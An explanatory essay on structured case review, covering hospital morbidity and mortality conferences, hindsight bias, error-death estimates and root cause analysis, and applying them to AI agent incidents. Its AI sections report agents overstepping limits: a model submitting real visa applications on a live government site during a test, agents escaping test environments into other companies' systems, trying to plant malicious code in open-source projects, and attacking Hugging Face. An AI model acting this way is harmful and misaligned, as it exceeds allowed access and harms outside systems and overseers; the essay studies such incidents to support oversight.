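# Structured Case Review of AI Agent Failures, and What Medicine's Reviews Teach

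## Case review, incidents and AI agents

A case review is a meeting or inquiry that examines one failure in a set format so that others can learn from it. For decades, hospitals have held these reviews after deaths and complications, often with disappointing results. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers and other software. By 2026 some agents had done things nobody asked them to do, and that year the companies that build them began to publish their own investigations. AI developers can learn from what worked in medicine's reviews and what didn't.

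*To Err is Human* (2000), a report on health care errors by the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, describes a typical case. A nurse who had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier set up three infusion pumps for a heart operation. These pumps feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, and one was a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthesiologist usually checked the pumps himself, but he was late from an earlier operation and only glanced at them. During surgery one pump let its drug run freely into the patient. The team treated the overdose and the patient recovered.

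Two weeks later the hospital's morbidity and mortality committee, where clinicians discuss what went wrong with their own patients, took up the case but made no progress. Somebody had thrown the tubing away, and engineers found the pump in working order. The anaesthesiologist was convinced that the tubing had been inserted incorrectly, and the nurse felt that he should have checked. Neither knew whether a pump could have a built-in mechanism to prevent free flow.

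The same overdose could have led to different kinds of inquiry. An auditor would have taken a sample of operations, most of them uneventful, and counted how often staff followed the rules for setting up pumps. A disciplinary panel would have asked whether the nurse or the anaesthesiologist broke a rule and deserved a sanction. In a lawsuit, the court would have asked whether the hospital owed the patient money, and each side's lawyers would have presented the facts that helped their client. A statistician would have added the overdose to a database and looked for trends across thousands of cases. In a case review, the reviewers ask how competent people came to overdose a patient and what the hospital should change before the next operation. The review produces no rates, because it covers one event, and it doesn't punish or compensate anyone. Its strength is that it records details, such as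 the late anaesthesiologist and the unfamiliar pump, that would probably be missing from a database.

### Error, near miss, incident, adverse event

The Institute of Medicine's example of a slip is a doctor who means to prescribe 1 mg of a drug but writes 10 mg. The plan was right, but the doctor carried it out wrongly. A doctor who picks the wrong drug because the diagnosis is wrong has made a mistake, which is a failure of planning. Slips and mistakes are both errors, and PSNet's patient safety primer, *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors*, also counts omissions, where somebody exposes a patient to danger by failing to do the right thing.

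The name for the event depends on how far the tenfold dose gets. If a nurse notices the odd figure and stops, the event is a near miss, meaning that it could have become an incident but did not. If the patient receives the dose, the event is an incident even if the patient feels nothing, because an incident is any event that does harm or crosses a safety boundary. If the dose injures the patient, the incident is also an adverse event, which is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the underlying disease. Adverse events do not always involve error. A patient may get pneumonia after an operation that everyone performed properly. If the pneumonia occurred because staff had washed their hands badly, it would be a preventable adverse event.

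Safety organisations differ on what counts as an incident. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Patient Safety Definitions* includes cases where a nurse hands a patient the wrong medicine and the patient recognises it and refuses. The Australasian College for Emergency Medicine (ACEM) treats near misses as one kind of incident. ACEM also has a category for danger without any event, as when staff carry a defibrillator to an emergency and find that it doesn't work, but nobody turns out to need it. For AI, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's similar concept of a hazard, which is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. These definitions matter because they determine which events people record.

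### Active failures and latent conditions

Much of the vocabulary for causes comes from the psychologist James Reason. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts two ways of explaining accidents. People who take the person approach look for forgetfulness, carelessness or recklessness in whoever was closest to the accident, and respond with retraining, discipline and more written procedures. People who take the system approach assume that staff will make mistakes even in the best organisations, and ask how and why the defences failed.

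An active failure, in Reason's terms, is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the patient or the machinery. Its effect is immediate and usually brief. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, builders, procedure writers and senior managers, and can lie dormant for years. Some, such as time pressure and understaffing, provoke errors, while others leave lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm that staff have learned not to trust. Reason pictured the defences as slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm follows when the holes in many slices briefly line up. In the tenfold overdose, writing 10 for 1 is the active failure. Latent conditions might include ordering software that accepts any dose, or a pharmacy with too few people to check.

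Nobody can predict the exact form of the next slip, but a hospital can find latent conditions before they hurt anyone. Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many are swatted, and latent conditions to the swamp that must be drained to stop them. The Institute of Medicine applied the same reasoning to the infusion pumps. A typical hospital would have retrained the nurse but left in place the crowded operating schedule, the missing checklist, the poor induction of new staff and the pump's design, so free-flow overdoses would probably have recurred.

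Reason held that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is involved, which is a good reason to study single cases. But the Institute of Medicine held that large accidents arise from mixtures of faults that are unlikely to occur together twice, so guarding against the last accident does little to prevent the next. Both can be right, but only if reviewers look past the particular chain of events to conditions that other accidents could share. Reason's evidence was also thinner than his later influence might suggest, because it consisted of examples of safe organisations rather than trials of a method. He cited aircraft maintenance, where investigators judged some 90% of quality lapses blameless, and the good safety records of aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control.

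### Hindsight bias

Everyone who reviews a case knows how it ended. Hindsight bias is the tendency to judge a past decision as plainly wrong because its outcome is known. The classic experiments are in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Fischhoff gave students in Israel a short passage about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read it with an added last sentence that presented a different outcome as what really happened, so the sentence was false for three of them. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

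Students who did not know the result rated a British victory 33.8% likely on average, while those who had read that the British won rated it 57.2% likely. Fischhoff ran the test six times with four different stories, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all of them, students rated an outcome as more likely when they had been told it happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. In the Gurkha story, readers who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.11 among readers who believed they had lost. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, and they overestimated how much they would have known.

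Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, from the replication register FORRT, lists a success from 2021 with 890 participants and a clear effect, and failures from 2024 and 2025. Fischhoff allowed that some change of mind is legitimate, because an outcome is evidence. Someone who hears of another Gurkha victory may reasonably think better of the Gurkhas. But a review committee should worry that people do not notice how much the outcome has changed their minds. When a cause looks obvious afterwards, reviewers stop searching early. The abstract of *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes the result as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have left to learn.

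### To Err Is Human and the count of deaths

Safety researchers knew these ideas long before most doctors took an interest in November 1999, when the Institute of Medicine released *To Err Is Human*. The report put deaths from medical errors in American hospitals at between 44,000 and 98,000 a year. Within two weeks, Congress had begun hearings and the president had ordered a government-wide study, according to *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* by Lucian Leape, a physician who had worked on one of the studies behind the figures.

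The Institute of Medicine extrapolated its range from hospital data in three states. In a study of hospitals in Colorado and Utah, 2.9% of stays involved an adverse event, and 6.6% of those events led to death. In New York the figures were 3.7% and 13.6%. American hospitals admitted 33.6 million patients in 1997, which gives about 64,000 deaths from adverse events at the Colorado and Utah rates and 169,000 at the New York rates. More than half of the adverse events came from preventable errors, and the estimated deaths due to error were 44,000 and 98,000.

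That last step is the weak one. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (2000) re-examined the original studies and could confirm the rates of adverse events but not the number of preventable deaths. The studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and nobody had formally tested how reliable the judgements of preventability were. Other critics objected that many of the patients would have died anyway. Leape replied that the New York study had left out the terminally ill, and that in 86% of the deaths it attributed to negligence, the error was a major factor rather than a small final one. He conceded that hindsight bias would inflate such a count, since the doctors who read the records knew who had died, but he thought the records missed enough errors to outweigh this.

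In 2001 Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer reviewed 111 deaths at seven veterans' hospitals. Their reviewers classed 6% of the deaths as probably or definitely preventable, according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*. But they estimated that only 0.5% of the patients would have lived another three months in good condition with the best care, and newspapers turned that into a national toll of 5,000 to 15,000. In *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, Leape (2001) pointed out that 6% of 111 is seven patients. His main objection was that the argument missed the purpose of studying accidents, because counting deaths does not make hospitals safer.

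In 2016 Martin Makary and Michael Daniel estimated that medical error causes 251,454 deaths a year. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2016) showed that this figure was a simple average of four earlier estimates, three of them from studies that had each found 14 deaths or fewer. Studies designed to judge whether deaths were avoidable usually find that 1% to 3% were, and the largest found 3.6%. Of roughly 700,000 hospital deaths a year, 3.6% is about 25,000. Part of the drop in estimates since 1999 could reflect an actual fall in avoidable deaths. Benjamin Rodwin, who led a later pooling of Canadian and European studies, told Medical Xpress (2020) that the early estimates may have prompted closer oversight and so reduced deaths.

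The lower figures are better supported because they come from studies designed to answer the question. Leape was still right that the case for fixing systems does not depend on the total. But inflated totals do harm. Shojania and Dixon-Woods warned that clinicians who are told they cause a third of hospital deaths will stop believing the people who want to make hospitals safer.

### AI agents as cases

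Unlike a chatbot that answers a question and stops, an agent works in a loop. The model reads its task and writes an action, such as a command to run or a button to click. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next action, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The transcript is the stored record of one such run, and the committee that discussed the infusion pumps had nothing like it. It normally holds the instructions, every action, whatever each tool returned and often the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers.

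Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a case that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in October 2026. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model submitted the real form on the State Department's public website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. Nobody was harmed, but this was an incident rather than a near miss because the model acted on a real government system.

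In Reason's terms, submitting the form was the active failure, and the broken practice page and the test's open route to the live website were latent conditions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan offer a finer scheme for agents, with three categories: system factors (choices in design and development), contextual factors (such as the tools an agent can use or a web page with malicious text), and cognitive errors (such as misunderstanding information). Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from the other two.

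AI agents' failures are varied enough to need case review. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* lists agents that broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, and agents that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. Counting such events would explain little, and their causes are likely to be complicated. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026) that agents are the most complex software systems humans have ever built, and he expects them to fail in strange ways.

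Each review is also worth more for agents than for nurses, because retraining a nurse changes only that nurse, while copies of a model share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training. A weakness in one copy is therefore present in all of them, whoever runs them. The potential reach is wide. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) note that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. They also report that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, other developers quickly found similar incidents of their own that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

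Identical copies of an agent also make it easier to reproduce a failure and count how often it happens, so statistical analysis may be more useful for agents than it has been for hospital staff. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats causal analysis of single incidents and analysis across many as complementary, and describes the whole practice as still at an early stage in AI safety. Analysis across many incidents needs a common classification and a reporting system, both of which depend on people reporting incidents.

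Medicine has had most trouble getting people to speak openly about failures. James Reason thought that an organisation cannot find the situations that repeatedly lead to error unless staff report mishaps and near misses, and that they will do so only if they trust it to distinguish honest error from blameworthy conduct, an arrangement known as just culture. An agent has no job to lose, but the engineers who set up its test do, and their employer has customers, regulators and investors to think of. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in the same month it filed to sell shares to the public. Blame may destroy the candour needed to learn from failures, but a promise never to blame anyone would protect the reckless as well as the honest. The central question is how far medicine's ways of managing this conflict can work for AI agents, where a model makes the error and the people who must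 speak up are those who built or deployed it.

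## The morbidity and mortality conference

The committee reviewed the infusion pump overdose at a morbidity and mortality conference, a regular meeting about deaths and complications. Morbidity means illness or injury, and many hospitals call the meeting "M&M rounds". Surgeons and anaesthetists developed the format in the early twentieth century.

### One session

Hospitals run the conference differently, but EMOttawa's *The Ottawa M&M Model* (2018), a guide by emergency physicians in Ottawa, describes one version in detail. It lists three criteria for choosing a case: the patient was harmed or nearly harmed, better care could have prevented it, and colleagues can learn from the case about biases in thinking or faults in the system. A case would qualify if a patient with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was harmed because a doctor missed the chance to give early antibiotics. EMOttawa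 prefers a case like this to a rare one, such as a painless tear in the aorta that a doctor might see once in ten years, because everyone in the room will soon treat sepsis again.

The doctor who treated the patient presents the case, because patient charts leave out much of what shaped a decision and a presentation by somebody else can easily turn into an accusation. In a half-hour slot, the presenter spends ten minutes on the case and the evidence about treatment, and ten on the analysis. She might explain that she settled on a diagnosis of influenza too early, and that the department was too short of nurses for anyone to recheck the patient's blood pressure. The last ten minutes are for discussion. A facilitator keeps time, stops the discussion from drifting into blame, and encourages nurses, pharmacists and others to speak.

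The group then agrees on its "bottom lines", a short list of what should change. EMOttawa warns against concluding that everyone should try harder next time, and prefers changes to the system over more training. Afterwards the facilitator circulates the list and takes it to the hospital's quality committee, which can turn it into policy.

*Informing best practice for conducting morbidity and mortality reviews* (Joseph, Garrubba and Melder, 2017) describes a 75-minute agenda. After a reminder about confidentiality, the group spends ten minutes reviewing progress on earlier recommendations. It then spends 15 minutes on the new case and the relevant literature, 25 on looking for causes, and ten on choosing who will work on each problem.

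Both versions depend on somebody choosing the right cases. Requiring cases to be preventable invites hindsight bias. In *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, De Vos, Verhagen and Hamming (2023) advise moderators to ask how the work was done rather than argue over whether anyone could have prevented the result. Their surgical department in Leiden now reviews every patient discharged in the past week, including those who did well, and every patient due in the next week.

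Selecting cases for the conference also leaves out a lot of harm. MDedge reports a comparison at Massachusetts General Hospital between the weekly surgical conferences and a registry. A reviewer had checked 1,439 operations for the registry, about a quarter of the total. The registry showed complications in 29% of cases and 28 deaths, while the conferences covered complications in 6% of cases and mentioned 14 of the deaths. Seven of the 14 missing deaths happened after the patient had moved to a medical ward or gone home, where the surgeons were less likely to hear of them. Surgeons can use a conference to explain individual deaths, but it is a poor way to count them.

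### Codman, Philadelphia and the training programmes

Ernest Codman, a surgeon at Massachusetts General in the early 1900s, argued that a hospital should follow every patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked. He called this the "end result" idea. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a review in *The Hospital* of one of his pamphlets, lists the questions he wanted answered for each case. What was the matter, and did the doctors find out beforehand? Did the patient get entirely well? If not, was the surgeon, the disease or the patient at fault, and how could the hospital prevent similar failures? A chief of surgery would read the week's case cards and write the probable cause of each failure on its card, which would take about an hour for a service of 50 to 100 beds.

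Massachusetts General did not adopt the system, so in 1911 Codman opened a small hospital. He published the results for 337 patients, 123 of whom had adverse outcomes. According to Hektoen International (2024), he sorted surgeons' errors into failures of knowledge, skill, judgement and diagnosis, and listed a lack of equipment separately as the institution's fault. After a woman died following a gallbladder operation, he wrote that he himself had "made an error of skill of the most gross character", according to the medical magazine Proto (2015).

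Codman also wanted his records used to decide surgeons' careers. He promised that they would help with "weeding out the super-annuated, the lazy and ill-trained surgeons", however senior they were. According to Donabedian in *The End Results of Health Care*, Codman's colleagues treated the new hospital as "an outlaw institution" and sent it few patients, so on average it was no more than half full. EMOttawa blames the rejection of Codman's system on its punitive slant. His ideas outlasted the hospital, and Liu (2005), in *Error in Medicine*, credits them with influencing the hospital standards that the American College of Surgeons issued in 1916.

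Today's conference owes more of its design to the Anesthesia Mortality Committee, which a group of anaesthetists set up in Philadelphia in 1935. Colleagues submitted deaths around the time of surgery for open discussion. The committee looked for cases in which it suspected an error, and aimed to recommend better care for similar patients rather than to rank doctors. Ruth, Haugen and Grove published its results in *Anesthesia Study Commission; findings of 11 years' activity* (1947). Liu points out that anaesthesia went on to lead medicine in reviewing errors and that its death rate fell dramatically. Drugs, monitors and training also improved over those decades, so nobody can say how much of the fall was due to the meetings.

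In 1983 the council that accredits American residency programmes, in which new doctors train as specialists, made the conference compulsory. According to Xiong, Johnson and colleagues (2016), in *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, surgical programmes must hold it weekly, while most medical specialties have no set frequency and tend to hold it monthly. Outside the United States the practice is common but often voluntary. In a survey of Austrian chief physicians, *Implementation status of morbidity and mortality conferences in Austrian hospitals*, 203 of the 314 who replied held such conferences. The true share may be lower, because the questionnaire went to 982 physicians and those who held conferences may have been more likely to reply.

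### Forgive and remember

The Philadelphia committee dropped Codman's plan to weed out bad surgeons, but doctors never stopped judging their colleagues at conferences. The classic account is *Forgive and Remember* (1979) by the sociologist Charles Bosk, who observed surgeons and their trainees at an American teaching hospital in the 1970s. Bosk found that senior surgeons cared more about what an error revealed about the person who made it than about how much damage it had done.

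In Bosk's terms, a trainee makes a technical error when they work conscientiously but lack the skill, as when a row of stitches leaks. A normative error is a breach of a surgeon's duties, such as hiding a complication or failing to tell a senior colleague that a patient is getting worse. Seniors forgave technical errors if the trainee admitted them and learned from them, but they remembered these errors and took note of any repeats. They took normative errors as a sign that they could not trust the trainee, who might lose their place in the programme even if the patient came to no harm. Trainees also got into trouble for what Bosk called quasi-normative errors, which meant ignoring a particular surgeon's personal preferences.

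The conference taught this code by example. De Vos and colleagues quote Bosk's description of it as "putting on the hair shirt of professional responsibility", a reference to the uncomfortable shirts that penitents once wore. The senior surgeon usually took the blame in public for failures in which juniors had played a part. Trainees saw that surgeons were expected to admit their mistakes, and that a respected surgeon could do so and keep the respect of colleagues.

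This kind of policing has some value for patients, because better equipment will not protect them from a doctor who conceals complications. It also means that people in the room form opinions of the presenter, even when the facilitator has said that nobody is there to blame anyone. Some departments have since changed their emphasis. Writing as the head of a surgical department in *Improving surgery*, Russell (2021) says that its conference now focuses less on individual performance and treats the surgeon as a "crew member" rather than the "captain" of the ship. Russell accepts that this has exposed real flaws in the system.

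### What observers heard

Until the early 2000s, little evidence existed about what happened in these meetings. For *Discussion of medical errors in morbidity and mortality conferences* (2003), Pierluissi, Fischer and colleagues trained young doctors to sit in and record what happened. Between July 2000 and April 2001, they observed 332 case presentations at four American teaching hospitals, 100 in internal medicine and 232 in surgery.

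| | Internal medicine | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 34.1 minutes | 11.7 minutes |
| Time spent listening to invited speakers | 43.1% | 0% |
| Time spent in audience discussion | 15.2% | 36.6% |
| Cases with an adverse event | 37% | 72% |
| Cases in which an error caused the adverse event | 18% | 42% |
| Such errors that the meeting discussed as errors | 48% | 77% |

Many of the medical conferences were more like lectures than case reviews. Even when an error had plainly harmed the patient, the physicians discussed it as an error only about half the time, though this figure is based on just 21 errors. Surgeons did so much more often, but in both specialties the people leading the discussion seldom used explicit words for error or admitted one of their own. UCSF's *Study reviews discussion of medical errors at hospital conferences* (2003) reports that four of the ten errors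 discussed in the medical conferences involved other specialists, such as radiologists or surgeons, compared with nine of 80 in the surgical conferences. A physician who went to every conference for a year would hear seven discussions of error, and a surgeon would hear 44.

Three of the four hospitals had ties to the same university, and Robert Wachter, who ran the medical service at one of them, told UCSF that many of the changes the researchers wanted had since happened. But the results for medicine were similar in a national survey of 295 directors of internal medicine programmes, which Liu cites. It found that 90% of the programmes had a conference or something like it, but fewer than one in eight of the cases presented involved a suspected error.

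Pierluissi's team suspected that the accreditation rules explained much of the difference, because surgeons had to present all deaths and complications every week and physicians did not. This is plausible, and it suggests that requiring people to present every case makes them more candid than asking them to be open does. But when every case must be presented, a surgeon with 12 minutes for each has little time to look for causes. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 38 studies and found that medical departments presented fewer cases and spent more effort on faults in the system. They found no direct evidence that either approach was better.

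### Actions and structured formats

After discussing a case, staff still have to act on what they discussed. François, Prate and colleagues (2016), in *Characteristics of morbidity and mortality conferences*, studied the results of these discussions at 59 conferences in three French university hospitals. They read a year of documents from each conference, sat in on one meeting and then followed every planned improvement for another year.

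The researchers traced 282 improvement initiatives to 42 of the 59 conferences and none to the other 17. About a quarter of the initiatives were new or revised checklists, protocols or policies. Staff carried out 76% of the initiatives at least in part, which is a good record for meetings that can't compel anyone to act. But only 53% of the initiatives had a named person in charge and 34% had a deadline. Staff assessed the effect of only 26%, half of them informally. At three of the conferences, staff used a structured method to find causes, and at eight they followed up on earlier decisions at every meeting.

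François and colleagues gave each initiative up to six points for having an owner and a deadline and for being completed and evaluated, then totalled the points for each conference. Of the conferences that scored at or above the median, 81% used a standard presentation with slides, compared with 29% of the rest. Keeping a record of decisions was also associated with a high score, but that link is partly a product of the method, because the researchers relied on written records to find the initiatives. The link with a standard presentation is more interesting, though departments that use one may simply be better organised in other ways.

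The Ottawa model offers a better test, because the researchers measured the meetings before and after changing them. Kwok, Calder and colleagues introduced the model to 24 clinical groups with 1,584 physicians at one teaching hospital (*Implementation of a structured hospital-wide morbidity and mortality rounds model*, 2016). They scored each group out of 24 on how well its meetings followed the model, and the median rose from 12 to 20. In online surveys, the share of participants who reported discussion of cognitive biases rose from 37% to 55%, and the share who reported discussion of system issues rose from 42% to 62%. The researchers found 45 actions that came directly from the new meetings and none from the old ones.

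The 45 actions are the strongest of these results. A higher score mostly shows that groups asked to follow the model did so, and *Quality Improvement Focused Morbidity and Mortality Rounds*, a later review, notes a risk of bias because the people who designed the model also designed the score. The survey figures are also unreliable. When the researchers asked participants in person instead of online, more than 85% reported both kinds of discussion. There was no comparison hospital, so some of the improvement might have come from the extra attention.

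Tests of standard templates have mostly been smaller. In *Morbidity and mortality conferences in general surgery*, Slater, Sekhon and colleagues (2020) found 21 studies of changes to surgical conferences, most of them in a single department and many based on questionnaires. In one, Kim and colleagues gave presenters in five surgical divisions a template and a 15-minute limit, and told them to look for the underlying cause. Attendees thought presenters became more specific about causes and what to do differently, but fewer people filled in the second questionnaire than the first. Lewis and colleagues did assign people at random, but to compare learning by video with learning in the room. Those on video appeared to learn as much.

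A template does not guarantee that reviewers will look for causes beyond individuals. De Vos and colleagues describe a children's surgery team that adopted a structured analysis and still attributed 79% of failures to individuals. The team considered this progress because it had previously blamed individuals for nearly all failures.

A systematic review of 19 controlled studies gives firmer support. Hospitals dealt with safety problems better and completed more improvements when they updated the conference's aims, standardised parts of the meeting and attached it to a formal quality committee. The effects on what doctors learned were inconsistent. Samost-Williams, Rosen and Hannenberg (2023), in *Perioperative team-based morbidity and mortality conferences*, reviewed meetings that bring together the different professions involved in an operation. They judged the meetings good for both safety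 and education, and found that preparation, a standard format and good facilitation increased the benefits.

Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation*, were more cautious. They screened 824 studies published between 2012 and 2021, of which 16 qualified, and 13 of those were surveys, mainly of people who ran or attended the meetings. They concluded that standard procedures and support from management are associated with better learning and more improvement, but that the evidence is too weak to say which format is best. People who attend a better-organised meeting will probably say it was better, and they may be right, but they can't tell from attending whether patients are safer.

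### Deaths

Joseph and colleagues concluded from 31 documents that morbidity and mortality conferences reduce mortality, though they acknowledged that the data were observational. Xiong and colleagues describe the two most striking examples. After one intensive care unit introduced a focused conference, cardiac arrests fell from 3.1 to 0.6 per 1,000 patients and deaths from 34 to 24 per 1,000. Gross mortality fell by 40% over four years in a group of hospitals studied by Antonacci and colleagues.

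Neither result can be attributed to the conference alone. The intensive care unit began auditing its patients as part of the same project, and a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other changes in the unit or in how sick its patients were. Slater and colleagues report that Antonacci's scheme also sent individual surgeons report cards on their errors, and that 3% of surgeons had their privileges restricted or removed. Deaths may have fallen because the hospitals stopped some surgeons from operating, as Codman advocated, rather than because of open discussion.

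Other studies have found no improvement in patients' outcomes. François and colleagues suggest that this is because the relevant events are too rare for a single hospital to detect a change. De Vos and colleagues doubt that anyone could separate the effect of a conference from everything else that affects a hospital's complication rate. The review by Steel and colleagues doesn't resolve the question, because it excluded studies of clinical outcomes. There is reasonably good evidence that a well-run conference produces franker discussion and more action, but the claim that it prevents deaths remains unproven, though these studies could easily have missed a modest benefit.

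### Teaching without change

In a hypothetical, much better version of the committee's meeting on the infusion pumps, the anaesthesiologist admits that he only glanced at the pumps, and the nurse explains that one of them was unfamiliar. An engineer shows how a drug can run freely through the tubing, and every trainee leaves knowing what to check. But nobody orders pumps that block free flow, writes a checklist or raises the matter again.

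Pierluissi's observers would have rated this meeting highly, because the staff discussed the error as an error and identified a cause. Bosk would have recognised a senior doctor publicly taking the blame. The meeting would have scored zero on the French index. De Vos and colleagues borrow the phrase "rinse and repeat" for meetings of this kind, in which the group hears a case, notes the lessons and moves on to the next.

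The teaching would probably have led the people in the room to check their pumps more carefully for a while. But trainees finish their programmes and new staff arrive. The nurse in the real case was new, so she would have missed even an excellent conference on the same subject held the previous year, whereas a pump that blocked free flow would still have protected her patient.

It may be too much to expect one meeting to provide both education and improvement. Steel and colleagues call this assumption ambitious, and several of the studies they reviewed found that the two aims interfered with each other. A hospital could reasonably use the conference for teaching and give the improvement work to another body, as the Ottawa model does with its quality committee, provided that someone takes the findings to that body and reports back to the conference.

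A meeting that only teaches would be even less useful for AI agents. A doctor who attends a conference can treat the next patient differently, but an agent does not attend and will keep behaving the same way until its developers change the model, its instructions, or its tools and permissions.

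## Root cause analysis and its critics

A root cause analysis is a structured inquiry that works back from an incident to the conditions that allowed it. It takes weeks, whereas a conference takes half an hour, and it should end with a list of remedies and the people responsible for them. Hospitals in many countries conduct one after a serious event. Researchers have debated since at least 2008 whether these analyses make patients safer.

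### Four days of chemotherapy in four hours

On 31 July 2006 a 43-year-old woman with advanced cancer went to a Canadian cancer centre for treatment. A nurse connected her to a portable pump that should have delivered a bag of fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, over four days. That evening the pump beeped and she found the bag empty. She had received the whole dose in about four hours. Her doctors had no antidote, and she died three weeks later. The centre called in the Institute for Safe Medication Practices Canada, a non-profit organisation. Its *Fluorouracil Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2007) shows how experienced people carry out the method.

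The first step was to form a team of three pharmacists, a cancer nurse, and a physician who was also a human factors engineer (someone who studies how design affects people's performance). Two staff members from the cancer organisation joined them but did not take part in the interviews with the people directly involved.

The team then built a timeline. Its members spent three days at the centre, interviewed staff, watched ordinary work and later had nurses test the pump's usability. The doctor had ordered 5,250 mg "over 4 days", but the pump needed a rate in millilitres per hour, so the nurse had to divide the dose by four days, then by 24 hours, then by the concentration of the solution. The correct rate was 1.2 millilitres per hour. The nurse forgot to divide by 24 and got 28.8. The pharmacy's label appeared to confirm this figure because it showed the amount per 24 hours first, with the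 hourly rate after it in brackets. A second nurse, on the way to another task, could not find a calculator, did the calculation mentally and on a scrap of paper, and agreed with the first nurse's figure.

Next, the team asked why each thing had happened, then asked why about each answer. The patient got an overdose because the pump ran 24 times too fast, and it ran too fast because the nurse had entered the wrong rate. The nurse had to work out the rate because the doctor's order left it out. The figure of 28.8 looked plausible because the nurse was new to the unit, had never given a four-day fluorouracil infusion, and was used to other drugs that ran at about that speed. The pump accepted it because it had no maximum rate for the drug and no display of how long the infusion would last. One line of questions led to the pharmacists, who had designed the label without knowing how the pump worked.

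Analysts write their answers as causal statements, which link a cause to an effect and then to the event it made more likely. ISMP Canada wrote 16. One was that the label carried an unnecessary 24-hour figure and did not make the critical information prominent, which made it easier to mistake the daily amount for the hourly rate. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2 Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) sets out rules for these statements. Under these rules, "The manual is poorly written" is too vague, but a team could write that the manual had tiny print and no pictures, so nurses rarely used it and were more likely to program the pump wrongly. A statement can include a human error only if the team also gives a cause for it.

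The actions came last, each with a time frame and a responsible body. ISMP Canada wanted the centre to put the pump rate in the doctor's order and take the 24-hour figure off the label, and it wanted manufacturers to build pumps with limits for each drug. The centre had changed the label without waiting for the report, and had begun to keep patients in the clinic for an hour so that a nurse could check the pump again.

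### From the veterans' hospitals to the rest

Psychologists and engineers developed root cause analysis, and industries such as aviation and nuclear power used it for decades before hospitals did. Medicine had relied more on statistics. Wald and Shojania, in *Root Cause Analysis*, give the example of American regulators, who had collected data on major blood transfusion errors since the mid-1970s. Statistics work for fairly common complications but are little help with a rare and serious error.

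Wu, Lipshutz and Pronovost (2008), in *Effectiveness and Efficiency of Root Cause Analysis in Medicine*, credit two organisations with bringing the method into American medicine in the mid-1990s: the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, and the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. The Joint Commission formally introduced the method in 1996, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*, and soon required an analysis after every "sentinel event", its term for the most serious incidents, such as deaths and permanent injuries. VA hospitals sent their reports to a national centre, which could compare them.

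By 2008 the VA had completed more than 7,000 root cause analyses and the Joint Commission had received nearly 4,100. Experts estimated that each analysis took 20 to 90 person-hours, so the VA's alone would have taken between 140,000 and 630,000 hours. Researchers who compared the VA's analyses with the reviews they replaced found that staff blamed individuals less and pointed more often to communication, policies and procedures. The comparison did not cover whether the resulting changes worked.

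### The action hierarchy

In 2001 the VA's national centre adapted a ranking that other industries had long used to protect workers. Its version, the action hierarchy, ranks a remedy higher the less it relies on people remembering to behave differently.

| Strength | Examples from the hierarchy | Remedy for the fluorouracil overdose |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Training, warning labels, new policies, one person reviewing another's calculation | Teach nurses to estimate the answer in their heads |
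| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, extra staff at busy times, two nurses calculating independently | Have the pump display how long the infusion will take |
| Stronger | Tubing that fits only the right socket, one model of pump throughout the hospital, fewer steps in a process | Use a pump with a preset maximum rate |

ISMP Canada proposed all three remedies in the last column, though it did not grade them on this scale. A busy nurse can forget to estimate, but a pump with a suitable limit protects the patient even when both nurses have made the same mistake. ISMP Canada compared such limits to the design of cars that can't be put into gear unless the driver's foot is on the brake. The National Patient Safety Foundation accepts that weaker actions such as training and policies are often necessary, but wants every analysis to produce at least one intermediate or stronger action.

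The ranking carries over to AI agents quite easily. If a model submits real visa applications during a test, its developer could add an instruction to use only the practice form, or block the test machine from reaching the live website. The instruction is a weak remedy because it depends on the model obeying every time.

### The case against

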